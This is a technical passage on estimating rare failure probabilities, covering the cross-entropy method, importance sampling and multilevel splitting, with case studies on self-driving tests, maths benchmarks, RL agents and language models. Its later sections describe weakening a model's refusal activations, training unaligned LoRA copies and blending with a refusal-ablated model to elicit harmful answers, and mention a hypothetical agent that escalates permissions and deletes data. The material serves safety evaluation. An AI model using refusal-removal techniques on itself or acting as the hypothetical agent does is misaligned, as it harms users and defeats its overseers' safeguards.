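Suppose again that failure means Z above 4, and let the family be the normal distributions with variance 1. The best centre is the average of Z given that Z exceeds 4. This average is 4.23, the density of Z at 4 divided by the probability that Z exceeds 4.

With very large batches and the top tenth kept each time, the algorithm gets there in three rounds:

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Level | New centre |
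|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

In the first round, a tenth of the draws exceed 1.28. The average of Z given that it exceeds 1.28 is 1.75, which becomes the new centre. In the second round, a tenth of the draws exceed 3.04, and the centre is updated in the same way. In the third round, the top tenth would lie above 4.6, which is past the target of 4, so the algorithm uses 4 as the level, and about a quarter of the draws exceed it.

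A proposal centred at 4.23 needs about 450 draws to reach 10% relative error, the same as one centred at 4. Three fitting batches of 1,000 would add 3,000 draws, so most of the draws would go to finding the proposal. The total is still about 900 times smaller than the 3.2 million draws that plain sampling needs.

### Divergence or variance

The tester wants an estimate with low variance, but the cross-entropy method minimizes the divergence instead. For a failure x, let R be the ratio Q\*(x)/Q(x; v), which is large when the proposal produces x too rarely. The average of R over all failures, in the proportions in which they really occur, is 1 plus the relative variance per sample, and the same average of ln R is the divergence. Suppose one failure in 100,000 has an R of a million. Those failures add 10 to the relative variance but only 0.00014 to the divergence. The cross-entropy method can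 therefore settle on a proposal that neglects a small group of failures, where minimizing the variance would not.

In simple problems the two criteria nearly agree. In the normal example, the centre with the lowest variance is 4.12, and using the cross-entropy centre of 4.23 instead raises the relative variance by less than 1%. *A Comparison of Cross-Entropy and Variance Minimization Strategies* (Chan, Glynn and Kroese, 2011) solves several problems exactly and gets the same parameters from both criteria. *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Chan and Kroese) compares them on a model of large losses in a loan portfolio. With 250 borrowers and a large-loss probability of about one in 100,000, the relative errors were 1.1% for cross-entropy and 1.0% for minimum variance.

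The main advantage of the divergence over the variance is that it is easier to minimize. When a proposal is a product of separate distributions, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the tester can fit each distribution on its own. The variance doesn't split up in this way, so minimizing it means searching over all the parameters at once.

### A family that is too simple, or too few failures

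The closest member of a family can still be useless. Suppose that the system also fails when Z is below −4, the score is the distance from zero, and the family is still the normals with variance 1. The average failing value is now 0 by symmetry, so the closest member is the target distribution itself and the method reduces to plain sampling. Trying to raise the level in stages doesn't help, because the centre stays near 0 and the level stays near 1.64.

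A richer family of distributions, which lets the algorithm adjust the spread as well, solves this. The algorithm then arrives at a normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4.23. This needs about 1,750 draws for 10% relative error, compared with 1.6 million for plain sampling and 450 for the two-part mixture described earlier. However, fitting more parameters takes more failing samples.

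If a batch contains only a few useful samples, the new proposal can overfit to them. This is especially risky when a variable takes its values from a list, because a value that doesn't occur in any of the failing samples gets a probability of zero. No later batch can then include that value, and the final estimate leaves out every failure that involves it. De Boer and colleagues recommend averaging each new fit with the previous proposal, which keeps the probabilities above zero but doesn't help find kinds of failure that no batch has sampled.

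Chan and Kroese show that a noisy fit can do very badly even when the family contains a good proposal. In their example, 50 coins each have a 10% chance of heads, and a failure is at least 30 heads, which has probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The best proposal gives every coin about a 60% chance of heads, but the algorithm estimates each coin's chance separately. With batches of 10,000, most of the fitted chances were between 56% and 66%, and the variance of the final estimate was about 20% higher than with a more careful fit. With 80 coins and a failure defined as at least 48 heads, the variance was more than 100 times higher.

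Kroese and colleagues give typical results for the 80-coin case, where the true probability is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The standard algorithm returned 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%, so its estimate was more than five reported standard errors too low. The more careful fit returned 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 1%. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw samples directly from the ideal proposal, then fits the family to them once, without weights or levels. This works if the random walk can reach the other failures from the one where it starts. If it can't, larger batches also help a good deal.

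### Simulated highway traffic

An early application of the method to neural networks was in self-driving. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, placed a simulated car among five others on a two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California. They tested two driving systems. One relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The other used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, and used lidar for the throttle.

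The target distribution had to describe ordinary traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several networks to imitate the drivers in recordings of this stretch of road published by the US Department of Transportation. In this kind of training, one network drives while a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The researchers then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 parameters in the driving networks' last layer, so that each draw from it produced a slightly different driver. The cars' starting positions, angles and speeds came from bell-shaped distributions over limited ranges.

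Their score was the shortest time to collision during a run, where time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if both kept their current speed and direction. A run counted as dangerous if its score fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. They measured distance from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other vehicle, so the score stays above zero even in a crash. A low score also doesn't always mean a crash, since two runs in their example videos both scored 0.23 seconds but only one crashed. They therefore estimated the probability of a very close encounter, which is related to the accident rate but not equal to it.

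The cross-entropy method then adjusted the distributions of the starting conditions and the averages of the 404 driver parameters. O'Kelly and colleagues let each of these averages move by no more than 0.01. This kept the drivers realistic and the weights numerically stable, but it also limited how dangerous the proposal could make the traffic. Under the fitted proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. The other drivers also braked hard and changed lanes more often.

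The proposal produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, far from the factor of thousands in the normal example. These are the estimates for the camera-based system, in dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors:

| Threshold (seconds) | Plain sampling, 50,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
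| 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

At the three lower thresholds, cross-entropy gives much smaller standard errors but also much smaller estimates. At 0.22 seconds, the relative error fell only from 41% to 31%. All four cross-entropy estimates are below those from plain sampling, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The low estimates could be due to chance, since the four rows share the same runs, but a proposal that neglected some kinds of dangerous encounter would produce the same pattern. For the lidar system, where 1.3 million plain runs served as a reference, three of the four cross-entropy estimates were also too low.

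The comparison also leaves out the runs used for fitting. Fitting took 20 batches of 1,000 runs for the camera-based system and 100 batches of 5,000 for the lidar system. The lidar total is five times the number of runs used for the final estimate.

O'Kelly and colleagues left it to future work to find methods that cope better with many dimensions, and driving researchers have since tried other methods. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists a 2019 paper by Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha on black-box assessment of vehicle safety, and several importance sampling studies of lane changes and surrounding traffic. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses deep importance sampling, in which a neural network helps construct the proposal.

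### Reliability on saturated benchmarks

On some benchmarks, nearly every language model now gets nearly every question right. A test with 1,000 questions cannot separate a model right 99.9% of the time from one right 99.999% of the time ("five nines"), although the first makes a hundred times as many mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the cross-entropy method to measure the difference in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

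They start from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and turn nine of the problems into templates with blanks. In one template, someone juggles a number of balls. A fraction of them are golf balls, a fraction of those are blue, and the model must say how many blue golf balls there are. The blanks are the juggler's name, the place, the type of ball, the two fractions and a multiplier that sets the number of balls. Each blank has a fixed list of values, all equally likely under the target distribution. Most templates have around 100,000 versions.

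The model answers each version K times, with K between 4 and 24, and its most common answer is used as the final answer. The model fails if that answer is wrong or there is a tie. Voting removes most one-off mistakes but not those that a particular problem causes repeatedly.

These mistakes were highly concentrated. In the juggling template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when the second fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. The model would correctly reduce the problem to 2/7 of 84 but then answer 12 instead of 24. In a template about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the ratio had a 1 for cups of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons.

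Kim and colleagues use a proposal with a separate list of probabilities for each blank. After each of ten batches, they set the probability of each value to 90% of its old probability plus 10% of that value's share of the failing samples' total weight. About 35% of the original uniform distribution therefore remains after the ten updates. They also draw a fixed share of the final proposal's samples, between 10% and 50%, from the target distribution. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

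Kim and colleagues use the ordinary importance sampling estimator, which is unbiased because, unlike some versions, it doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. The weights depend only on which problem is sampled, because the model generates its answers the same way under both distributions.

With a 10% share from the target distribution and the largest K for each model, the method reduced the number of samples needed for a confidence interval of the same width by a factor of 1 to 156 compared with plain sampling. The median over 17 combinations of model and template was 4.6. The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, with votes over 16 answers. With votes over 4 answers, the saving on the same template was 6%. The method saved nothing for Gemini on a popcorn template where the model failed 2.6% of the time, because those failures were common and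 spread out.

A tester who used the method on a new model would probably save somewhat less than Kim and colleagues report. They generated all the answers in advance and replayed them, so they could try many batch sizes and report the one that needed the fewest samples to give accurate intervals. They also included the fitting samples in the final sample, although their formula assumes fresh draws from the final proposal. Counting the two separately could at most double the number of samples.

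The estimated failure rates with votes over 16 answers give no single ranking of the models:

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and remoras | 0.061% | 0.025% | 0.033% |
| Rolling a die | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| Popcorn | 4.5% | 0.37% | 2.6% |
| Fruit harvest | 0.31% | none seen | 0.095% |
| Juggling | 0.11% | 0.052% | none seen |
| Filling trays | none seen | 0.16% | none seen |

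Kim and colleagues emphasize the first row, where all three models are right more than 99.9% of the time but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. Qwen is also the worst on most other templates, including three not in the table on which only Qwen failed. But gpt-oss and Gemini each beat the other on three templates, so which of them is more reliable depends on the problems users give them.

None of the measured failure rates is as low as 0.001%, the rate that corresponds to the five nines in the paper's title. The lowest, for gpt-oss on the remora template with votes over 24 answers, is 0.017%, or about one in 6,000. Where a model never failed, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.00053%, based on a million votes. These votes reuse between 16 and 40 stored answers per problem, so they contain less information than a million votes over fresh answers would.

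This version of the method would be hard to use at lower failure rates. No score measures how close the model came to answering a maths problem wrongly, so Kim and colleagues do not use rising levels, and a batch with no failures leaves the proposal unchanged. At a true failure rate of one in 100,000, the proposal would still be uniform after ten batches of 500 about 95% of the time, and even a batch of 100,000 would contain only one failure on average.

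## Weaker or altered copies of a model as proposals

When a system fails once in 100,000 runs, a tester will see too few failures to fit a proposal to them. A related system that fails often can supply more. It may be an earlier version from partway through training, or a copy of the finished model altered to behave badly. The tester samples from the related system, or uses its failures to decide where to sample, and then weights the samples so that the estimate still describes the original system. This saves samples only if the two systems fail in similar ways.

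### Learning from earlier, weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied this idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. One kind of agent drove a simulated car along a randomly shaped track and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Learning to predict its falls from its own record would have taken many more episodes than the training itself. They also ruled out the cross-entropy method, because their failures were yes-or-no outcomes without a score that could rise in stages. (The lowest height reached by the head might have served as a score, but they did not try it.)

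The agents had failed much more often earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues used records from that period to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. When the stage is set to the final one, the network estimates f(x), the chance that the finished agent fails from start x. This chance can be anywhere between 0 and 1 because the agent and the simulation may be random.

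The best proposal is then different from the ideal one described earlier. The mean square of a recorded value is the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) over all starts, and it is smallest when

Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x)

If every start has some chance of failing, sampling starts in proportion to P(x)f(x) has exactly the same variance as plain sampling. Nearly all the draws are risky starts, and the few failures from safe starts get large weights. Suppose 1% of starts fail one time in 100 and the rest fail one time in a million. Sampling in proportion to P(x)√f(x) then takes about half of the draws from each group, and the variance is about 25 times lower than with plain sampling.

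To draw from this proposal, the tester picks a start x from the target distribution, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise picks again. Running the predictor takes far less time than running the agent, so the tester can reject thousands of starts quickly. The predictor only has to estimate how risky starts are relative to one another, and the failures of weaker agents contain much of that information. If every prediction is ten times too high, the proposal stays the same and the error cancels out of the weights.

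These are the numbers of episodes needed with and without the predictor. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are the numbers of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time.

| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
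| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Driving: estimate the probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid: estimate the probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

Estimating the failure rate saves much less than searching for failures, because a search can keep returning to one weak spot while an estimate has to include every kind of failure. The search savings fall to 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid when they are measured in time instead of episodes and the time to train the predictor is included.

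Uesato and colleagues' estimates converged on independent reference values from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, which is good evidence that the predictor had not missed an important group of failures. Without such a reference, the tester has to assume that the finished agent fails in much the same way as its predecessors. That assumption can be wrong. A simpler search method, which reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

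Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided sampler and using the plain estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the computation. It protects against a poor predictor when failures are fairly common, but if the predictor misses a very rare kind of failure, plain sampling will probably miss it too.

They also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Under plain sampling, 36 of the versions never failed, so they could not be ranked. The version chosen using the guided estimates failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by plain sampling. Choosing the latest version would have been a poor rule, since reliability did not improve steadily over training.

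### Steering a language model towards failure

A tester who has no earlier versions of a language model can alter the finished one. To estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, Angell and colleagues use activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations as it generates text. They weaken the activations associated with refusing, which makes harmful answers more common.

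To compute an answer's weight, divide each token's probability under the original model by its probability under the steered one, and multiply these ratios together. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like those the original model would give, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to keep the proposal close to the original.

The first is to mix the two models. At each step, the proposal averages the two models' token probabilities, with a fixed share for the original model and the rest for the steered one. If the original model's share is 10%, no single token's factor in the weight can exceed 10. This is a weaker guarantee than Kim and colleagues' cap on the entire weight, because the factors multiply over the length of the answer.

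The second adjustment is to have the steered model write the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. Every token after the switch contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight, so only the opening affects it. This works well if the opening largely determines whether the answer will be harmful.

The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point define a family of proposals. Angell and colleagues chose among them with the cross-entropy method, using harmful answers generated under randomly chosen settings. Testing another combination of settings takes one pass over the existing answers and no new sampling. They made the choice on a tenth of the queries and then used the chosen settings for every query.

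The main test covered the 313 harmful requests and five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 reweighted answers with one from 10,000 answers from plain sampling. Most pairs agreed closely, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, where 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. For all five models, the proposal chosen by cross-entropy had a lower squared error than proposals with other steering strengths.

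They also tested harmless queries that might lead a model into sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (invented facts), with 20 queries for each trait. One asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal invented for an internet hoax. For these tests they steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards the trait itself, and a larger model judged whether each answer was coherent and showed the trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in both models.

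The method requires access to the model's internal activations, so outside testers who can only query the model cannot use it.

### Estimates that plain sampling cannot check

The agreement between the two estimates is evidence only for fairly common failures. With 10,000 plain answers, the smallest possible non-zero estimate is one in 10,000, based on a single harmful answer. Even ten harmful answers give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

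Angell and colleagues left out queries for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful. This is understandable, since there was nothing to compare with, but it skews the comparison for rare failures. A query with a true probability of one in 20,000 has a 39% chance of producing at least one harmful answer and entering the comparison. If it does, its reference value is at least twice the true one, so a perfectly accurate estimate would look too low.

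Some of their estimates are far below this range. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B. Checking the Phi-4 figure to within 10% would take about 20 trillion answers sampled directly from Phi-4. Harmful answers may really be that rare, or the steered model may have produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never give and missed the likelier ones. The weights of the sampled answers could look the same in both cases. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was exactly zero, which means only that no sampled answer was harmful.

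### Training a proposal without seeing a failure

Angell and colleagues need some harmful answers before they can choose a proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that obtaining these answers can itself be a rare-event problem. Their method trains a copy of the model to fail more often and needs no failing examples to start. They use LoRA, a form of training that takes little compute, leaves the original parameters unchanged and fits a small set of additional ones.

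The training signal comes from a surrogate, a quantity that rises as failure becomes more likely and is informative even for texts that don't fail. In the main experiments, failure means that a chosen token appears in a short text, and the surrogate is the log-probability the model gives this token, averaged over all steps. Training can therefore raise the token's probability long before the token first appears.

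If training did nothing else, the copy would produce the token constantly in texts that the original would hardly ever write. To show what a good proposal needs, Yang and colleagues split the relative variance per sample into two parts:

relative variance = (1 − r)/r + D/r

Here r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how unevenly the proposal covers the failures. It is zero if the proposal produces failures in the same proportions as the original. In the normal example, where failure means a value above 4, the proposal centred at 4 has r = 1/2. The first part is 1 and the second is 3.5, which add up to the 4.5 found earlier. With the proposal centred at 8, nearly every draw is a failure, so the first part is almost zero, but the second is about 11,000.

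It would be natural to train the copy to keep D small, but D is hard to measure. The failures that contribute most to it are the ones that the proposal almost never produces, so they are usually absent from the samples. Yang and colleagues instead penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the original model. They can compute it at every step of a sampled text by comparing the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens. Training then maximizes

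surrogate − λ × divergence

The constant λ changes during training according to the effective sample size. If a few large weights dominate a batch, λ rises and pulls the copy back towards the original. If the weights are even, λ falls and lets the copy move further away. The calculation uses every text in the batch at first, then only the failures once they make up 10% of the batch. Training stops after 300 rounds of 128 texts each, and the final estimate comes from fresh samples.

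Yang and colleagues caution that the effective sample size still does not account for failures that never appear in the sample. The penalty cannot restore them if the surrogate favours other failures.

They tested the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. They obtained reliable reference values with the same principle as Kahn and Mann's dice. They added up the probabilities that the model gave a token at each step until it appeared, instead of counting how often it appeared. About a million ordinary texts were enough to measure a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.74%. A tester interested only in single tokens would therefore not need the trained copy. The single-token events stand in for failures that only a judge can recognize, for which no such shortcut exists.

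The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 Small writing ten tokens. Other tokens may come between the required ones. A method meets the standard if at least 95% of its repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needs about 3/p samples for this, roughly enough to avoid an estimate of zero.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from trained copy | Saving in samples | Saving in computing time, with training |
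|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.02 |
| "the", "was", "people", in that order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 113 | 0.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |
| One rare token (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000 | 1,750 |

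A saving below 1 means that plain sampling takes less compute. For the most common event in the table, training the copy makes the estimate take about 60 times as much compute. For events made up of several tokens, training starts to reduce the total compute at a probability of around one in 20,000, and the advantage grows quickly for rarer events. For single tokens in texts of 50 tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the whole procedure took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, while plain sampling would have taken more than three weeks.

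The accuracy standard in the table is loose, and the savings shrink when the tester requires more accuracy. With only 128 samples after training, the errors were larger on the rarest single tokens. For events with probability below 10⁻⁷, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. That accuracy may be enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two similar models.

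Yang and colleagues tested a version of their own method in which training could adjust only a single steering vector, though they did not run Angell and colleagues' method. The steering-vector version lost more of its advantage than the LoRA version as the accuracy standard became stricter. They also fitted steering vectors by a form of the cross-entropy method, which gave no measurable saving on the 50-token texts. Simple steering may therefore be too restrictive for the rarest failures, even when the search has a good signal to follow.

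To work on real harms, the method needs a suitable surrogate. The choice is obvious for tokens. For an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of the delete command, which is necessary for the failure but not sufficient. Many sampled runs would include the command without doing damage, which wastes samples but doesn't distort the estimate. A surrogate that misses some kinds of failure is much worse, because the copy may almost never produce them.

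They tested this problem on a small scale by training a copy to produce "connect" and then using it for events that also required other tokens or accepted alternatives to "connect". The error grew in both cases. This matters because a tester may revise the definition of harm after building the proposal. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, raise the same concern about proposal-based methods in general.

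### Extrapolating from altered models

An altered model can also be used without importance weights. Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, measures how often a series of blended models fail and extends the trend to the original. It builds on a technique that Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, developed to reveal rare misbehaviour by exaggerating the difference between two models' logits. Goodfire's technique made harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common in one experiment with a small Llama model trained partly on bad medical advice, but it did not estimate how common they were without the exaggeration.

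Logit path extrapolation works between the two models instead of going beyond them. Its developers used Qwen 3 4B and a copy altered so that it seldom refuses. The steps are:

1. At each token, compute both models' logits and take a weighted average. A share of 0 for the original gives the altered copy, and a share of 1 gives the original.
2. Sample answers at several shares and record how often the blended model complies with a harmful request.
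3. Plot the logarithm of this rate against the share, using only rates below 50%, and fit a straight line.
4. Read off the value of the line at a share of 1.

If the compliance rate were 10% at a share of 0.6 and 1% at a share of 0.7, the line would fall tenfold for every 0.1 and reach one in 100,000 at the original model, so the tester could estimate that rate without having to observe such a rare event.

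The developers of logit path extrapolation tested it on harmful requests with which Qwen 3 4B had not complied in 100 attempts. The task was to separate the requests with which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those with which it never did. Logit path extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts and did better than importance sampling.

Neither result shows that the estimated probabilities are accurate. The test measured only how well each method ranked requests from the first group above those from the second. Like Wu and Hilton's calibrated scores, it was unaffected by errors that multiply every estimate by the same constant. The importance sampler in the comparison drew directly from the altered copy, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, and a tuned sampler might have done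 better.

The developers observed the straight line, and they acknowledge that it may not hold in other settings. If everything depended on a single choice between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, averaging the logits would make the log odds exactly linear in the share. Small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds, so the log probability would be nearly linear too. This argument does not cover real answers, which involve many choices among thousands of tokens and can usually fail in several ways.

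One critic gave an example in which a model can insult the user in two ways. The original model calls the user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million. The altered copy often says "numbskull" but almost never says "buffoon". As the share of the altered copy grows, "numbskull" becomes more common and "buffoon" does not, so the measured trend reflects only "numbskull". Extrapolating that trend to the original model gives an estimate of one insult per million answers, but the true rate is 11 per million.

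Importance sampling with the altered copy as the proposal would probably give the same wrong answer, since a run of ordinary length would contain no "buffoon". With enough samples, however, the word would turn up with a very large weight and correct the estimate. Extrapolation can't be corrected this way, because more samples at the same shares would only make the tester more certain of the wrong line. The tester would see "buffoon" only at shares close to 1, where insults are nearly as rare as in the original model.

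## Splitting over inputs and activations

Splitting requires only a score that measures how close a sample is to failure, not a proposal or weights. It moves the samples toward failure in stages, each time copying those with the highest scores and discarding the rest. The samples can be partly written texts, but in the methods below they are complete inputs or a network's internal activations.

### A product of larger probabilities

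Let S be the score of a random case, and say that the case is a failure when S reaches a threshold L. The tester places n levels, L₁ to Lₙ, below the threshold. A case can't reach a high level without also reaching every lower one, so the failure probability is a product:

P(S ≥ L) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L given S ≥ Lₙ)

In the normal example, where failure means that a standard normal variable Z exceeds 4, the score can be Z itself. A tenth of all draws exceed 1.28, a tenth of those exceed 2.33, a tenth of those exceed 3.09, and a tenth of those exceed 3.72. Of the draws above 3.72, 31.7% exceed 4. Multiplying these shares gives a failure probability of 0.1⁴ × 0.317, or 3.17 in 100,000.

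Each share is easy to estimate by counting if we have enough samples above the previous level, but those samples are hard to get. Splitting makes them from the samples that passed the earlier levels. If we instead drew from the whole bell curve and threw away everything below 3.72, we would be back to plain sampling.

### Copying and moving the survivors

The tester seldom knows in advance where to put the levels. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, describe adaptive multilevel splitting (the engineers' subset simulation), which places them during the run. If the tester keeps a tenth of the samples each time, it works like this:

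1. Draw N samples from the target distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the samples reach.
3. Discard the samples below this level, and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N samples again.
4. Move each copy by Markov chain Monte Carlo, without letting it fall below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the next level would be at or past the failure threshold. Then count the share r of the current samples that fail.

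The estimate is 0.1ⁿ × r, where n is the number of levels passed.

Step 4 moves the copies of each survivor apart, because identical copies add no information. In the normal example, suppose a copy is at 1.5 after the first level of 1.28, and the algorithm proposes a small random step to 1.9. The bell curve is about half as high at 1.9 as at 1.5, so the algorithm accepts the step with a probability of about one half. It always rejects a step to 1.2, because that is below the level. When a step is rejected, the copy stays where it is. After many steps, the copies are distributed like ordinary draws that land above 1.28.

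The cross-entropy method fits a distribution to the survivors. With normal distributions of variance 1, it made no progress when the system also failed below −4. Splitting keeps the survivors themselves, so if the score is the distance from zero, there are survivors on both sides and the number of samples needed hardly changes.

### How many samples splitting needs

In the ideal case, every moved copy is a fresh, independent draw from the region above the level. Each stage is then a plain sampling problem with a probability of 0.1 instead of one in 30,000. Plain sampling has a relative variance of (1 − p)/(pN), which is 9/N when p is 0.1. Small relative variances of independent factors add up when the factors are multiplied. If q is the share kept at each level, this gives

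relative variance = [n(1 − q)/q + (1 − r)/r] / N

Cérou and Guyader prove that, for large N, finding the levels during the run gives the same variance as placing them perfectly in advance. The only extra computation is sorting the scores.

With four levels and a final share of 0.317, the bracket is 36 + 2.2 = 38.2. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 3,800 samples at each of five stages, or about 19,000 in total. That is about 40 times the 450 draws needed with a well-placed normal proposal, but splitting doesn't require designing a proposal.

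Discarding fewer samples at a time is more efficient in the ideal case. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, study a version that replaces a small, fixed number of the lowest samples at each step. The estimate's relative variance approaches −ln(p)/N as N grows. For Z above 4 this is 10.4/N, so about 1,040 samples give a relative variance of 0.01. Each is replaced about ten times on average, for a total of roughly 12,000 draws.

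| Failure when Z exceeds | Plain sampling | Normal proposal centred on the threshold | Splitting, top tenth kept | Splitting, a few replaced at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74,000 | 340 | 7,300 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 3.2 million | 450 | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 349 million | 570 | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| 6 | 101 billion | 690 | 81,000 | 45,000 |

The computation required for splitting grows roughly with the square of the number of zeros after the decimal point in the failure probability, while plain sampling takes ten times as much computation for each additional zero.

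These counts leave out the steps that move the copies. Each step usually takes a run of the system to check that the new position is still above the level. With 1,000 steps per copy, a setting used by Webb and colleagues, the four rounds of moves for Z above 4 take 15 million runs, nearly five times as many as plain sampling. For Z above 6, the moves take about 73 million runs, compared with 101 billion for plain sampling. Splitting with long chains is therefore worthwhile only for very rare failures.

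Shorter chains require fewer runs, but they leave the copies close to their originals. This dependence adds terms to the variance in Cérou and Guyader's full formula. These terms are never negative, so the ideal formula gives the smallest possible error.

The ideal version is also unbiased, even with few samples. Bréhier and colleagues state one condition for this, that the score varies continuously, so that two independent samples never tie. Scores of altered pictures satisfy it fairly well, but the length of a chatbot's answer may not, because it is a whole number of tokens.

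### Image classifiers and simulated driving

Webb and colleagues apply splitting to classifiers, using a score that can be computed from any classifier's logits: the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the original label. The score is negative while the network keeps the original label and reaches zero when the label changes. They limit how far each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, may differ from its value in the original picture.

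Webb and colleagues had to add a stopping rule, because if no alteration changes the label, the levels approach zero but never reach it, and the algorithm runs forever. The running estimate can only fall, so they stop once it drops below a chosen floor and report a probability of zero.

The first test used a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide and is small enough for formal verification. Exact solvers had already established that the network can violate 172 of the 500 safety properties in the test set and cannot violate the other 328. Splitting with 10,000 samples per level found violations of all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for all 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples missed eight of the rarest violations. A plain run took about three minutes, and a typical splitting run took about three seconds.

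A violation found by splitting proves that the property can fail, just as one found by a solver does, but a property may still be violated when the estimate is zero. The zeros were all correct on these 500 properties, but confirming this required the solvers' answers.

Webb and colleagues then tested splitting on images, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (both small colour photographs). Where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure, splitting gave closely matching estimates. Chain length mattered more as the dimension grew. On MNIST, 250 steps per copy gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10, with about four times as many dimensions, needed longer chains for the same accuracy.

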